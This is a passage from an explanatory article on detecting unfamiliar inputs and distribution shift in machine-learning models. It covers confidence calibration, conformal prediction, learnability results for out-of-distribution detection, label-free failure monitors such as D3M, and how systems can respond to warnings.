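The same test gave even worse results for BART, a small language model from before the era of chatbots. Li and colleagues used a version that judged whether one sentence followed from another and was right 96 per cent of the time. When the test passed 95 per cent of familiar examples, it also passed more than 95 per cent of examples from one new collection and more than 92 per cent from another. The confidence scores were therefore almost useless for telling which collection an example came from. This matters less for the first new collection, because its questions are of the same kind as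 the familiar ones and have the same possible answers, and a model can answer many of them correctly.

A chatbot raises an extra difficulty because the probability it gives to a sentence depends on the wording as well as the facts. A user can get around this by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, which works much like an ensemble. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which suggested that it was guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence of truth, because a chatbot can repeatedly give the same wrong answer when a misconception is common in its training text.

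The scoring rule that subtracts points for wrong answers also depends on the model's confidence being reliable. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time when it is 95 per cent sure can decide well when to answer. If it is equally sure on unfamiliar questions but right only half the time, it will answer many questions that it should leave unanswered. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its further training, but it could still have been overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

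### A guarantee that depends on familiar cases

Conformal prediction turns any model's past errors into a range with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose the electricity company tests its fitted line on 99 days that it did not use for training, and sorts the sizes of the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For 90 per cent coverage, it takes the error in position

0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90

If the 90th error is 1.7 gigawatts, the company adds and subtracts 1.7 from each new forecast.

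The proof assumes only that the new day is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. With probability 90/100 it is among the 90 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than 1.7. The argument also works for a bad model, though the range is wider.

A day at 35°C is not exchangeable with days between 5 and 25°C. The company's range for demand on the hot day is 40.8 to 44.2 gigawatts, but true demand is 57.5. Reweighting the old errors cannot restore the guarantee, because none of the 99 days they came from was hot.

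Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all days. If 5 of the 99 test days had been hot, with errors of about 15 gigawatts, the 90th smallest error would still have come from an ordinary day. The range would then cover about 95 per cent of ordinary days and no hot ones, or about 90 per cent of all days.

### Can any detector work everywhere?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether better algorithms could solve the general problem of detecting unfamiliar data. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, approaches the best result its type of model can achieve as it gets more examples. It must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. They prove that if all combinations are allowed, no such algorithm exists for any type of model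 that can label some inputs familiar and others unfamiliar.

A system cannot always tell that a situation is unfamiliar, partly because unfamiliar situations can look like familiar ones. Suppose 10 per cent of familiar images and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones are blurred, and the blurred images in the two groups cannot be told apart. If 1 image in 100 is unfamiliar, 10,000 images include 990 familiar blurred images and 50 unfamiliar ones, so the best rule is to treat blurred images as familiar. If half the images are unfamiliar, there are 500 familiar blurred images and 2,500 unfamiliar ones, so the best rule is to treat them as unfamiliar. The training data are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which rule to use.

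Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. In the earlier example of points along a line, the odd-numbered points could be familiar and the even-numbered ones unfamiliar. A detector that accepts everything within some range would accept both kinds. Fang and colleagues show that for a standard kind of neural network, if the only restriction is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels, so the result is of little practical help.

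*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, gives a more useful condition for cases where developers work with a limited number of familiar datasets. Detection is then learnable if and only if one model can be nearly the best at both classifying the familiar data and rejecting every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany them. A model can plausibly meet this condition when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style. The theorems therefore allow for detectors that work well in a particular setting, but Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one that works in every setting.

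### Detecting failure without the right answers

A hospital may care more about whether its model has become worse than about whether its patients have changed, and it often has to judge the model before it knows the outcomes. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called D3M that checks for growing disagreement among models that all fit the training data.

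D3M treats the last layer of the network as a range of plausible layers instead of a single one. It draws many alternative sets of predictions from that range for a batch of familiar cases, and records the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers. Repeating this for many familiar batches shows how much disagreement is normal. In use, D3M makes the same calculation for each new batch and raises an alarm if the result exceeds, say, 90 per cent of the familiar values, so about one familiar batch in ten causes a false alarm.

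| Test in which the model had become worse | Alarms with 10 cases | With 20 cases | With 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tumour images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The results for heart patients varied widely between runs. An earlier method, Detectron, did better in six of these nine comparisons, but it needs the original training data and must retrain a model during monitoring. Hospitals may want to avoid this because of privacy and cost.

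Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy hardly changed in later years, and the D3M monitor raised few alarms. A model trained only on patients aged 18 to 52 became less accurate as the researchers added other age groups, and D3M detected this. This difference matters because a monitor that reacts to every change in the data would interrupt a model that still works.

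No monitor of this type can detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same, as they do when households replace their heaters.

### When the records change, not the customers

An alarm also does not identify what needs repair. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues describe a music service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, which probably means more of them will leave, or because a database fault fills in zeros even though the subscribers have not changed.

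Existing methods use old cases with known outcomes to estimate the model's current performance, but they assume one of these explanations. The researchers simulated each problem and compared the estimates with the true F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error if one assumes new behaviour | Error if one assumes faulty records |
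|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Making the wrong assumption was worse than ignoring the change. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes in the old records by damaging them in the same way as the new ones and reweighting them to match the current subscribers. They then run the model on the result. Across twelve other datasets with simulated missing values, this method cut the average error in estimated accuracy from 3.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

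The method also estimates how much each repair would improve the predictions. In one simulated week, a fault affected many subscribers' profiles, but repairing it would hardly have helped. Correcting a smaller-looking fault in the payment data would have helped most. In another week, the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled, and the method missed the resulting sharp drop in performance. All the added faults were artificial, and in the main tests the researchers assumed that engineers had already identified them correctly, so real faults may be harder to recognise.

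Before a system goes into use, safety engineers define its operational design domain, the conditions for which they have assessed it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses traffic signs to show that this domain can differ from what the training data covers. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car designed for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. A detector that only checks whether the car is in Europe would not flag the rare sign as unfamiliar. The review also recommends that developers decide in advance how to respond to each alert, including what the system should do immediately.

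### What a system can do with a warning

A system that detects an unfamiliar case can abstain, hand the decision to a person or fall back on a simpler rule. For example, a tumour classifier can leave an image to a pathologist, and a hospital can return to the checklist it used before it had a model. If the warning concerns a whole batch of cases, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a closer audit, retraining, or running a replacement alongside the existing model before anyone relies on the replacement.

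Each response has a weakness. People need time and attention to take over, and in Tempe the driver was watching a television show. Waymo's staff could confirm single junctions but not all the junctions in a city at once. A simpler rule also has to suit the new situation. On the 35°C day, even copying the nearest recorded day gives a forecast that is far too low.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 40 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the familiar ones. It raises 40 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 7 per cent of its alarms are correct, and it misses 60 unfamiliar inputs. AUC doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so a detector can have a good AUC and still have this problem. For such cases, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends AUPRC, which takes into account the share of alarms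 that are correct.

Whether 7 per cent is good enough depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed ones. If starting a reserve power station costs £50,000 and prevents a shortage that would cost £5 million, starting it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a shortage is above 1 per cent. The same rate could be useless on a busy ward, where staff who see mostly false alarms may stop responding to them. But suppressing alarms can also be harmful, as Uber's delayed braking was in Tempe.

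Sometimes no response is safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that brakes hard on a fast road because of an unfamiliar object may be hit from behind. An electricity company cannot abstain, because it has to plan for some level of demand. It can hold more power in reserve, but only if it has already built or bought the capacity. In such cases a last-minute warning achieves little, so developers have to prepare the system in advance or keep it out of the situation, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off fast roads where floods were likely.

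When inputs differ only mildly from the training data, Li and colleagues prefer a model that still performs well to one that flags the inputs as unfamiliar. These two aims can conflict. Some developers train a model to be uncertain about a large collection of unrelated images, and in the researchers' test this training lowered accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10 per cent.

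### Simulating rare cases

Developers can simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous to record. They can vary a simulated pedestrian's speed and path thousands of times without risk to anyone, and a generator such as StormGen can produce rainstorms more severe than any in its training data. Developers can use these simulated cases to train the model, test its fallback or train a detector to recognize unfamiliar inputs.

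But a simulation contains its designers' assumptions. If the electricity company simulates days at 35°C but leaves out air conditioning, a model trained on those days will still forecast too little demand. Because 35°C is now within its training data, the model may assign high confidence to the forecast, and a distance check would no longer give a warning.

Developers also have to think of a kind of situation before they can include examples of it in training. Li and colleagues tested a version of this problem by training a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, because they resemble cups. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups or skyscrapers. More examples of cups would not have fixed this, and the developers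 would have had to think of adding small animals to the third class.
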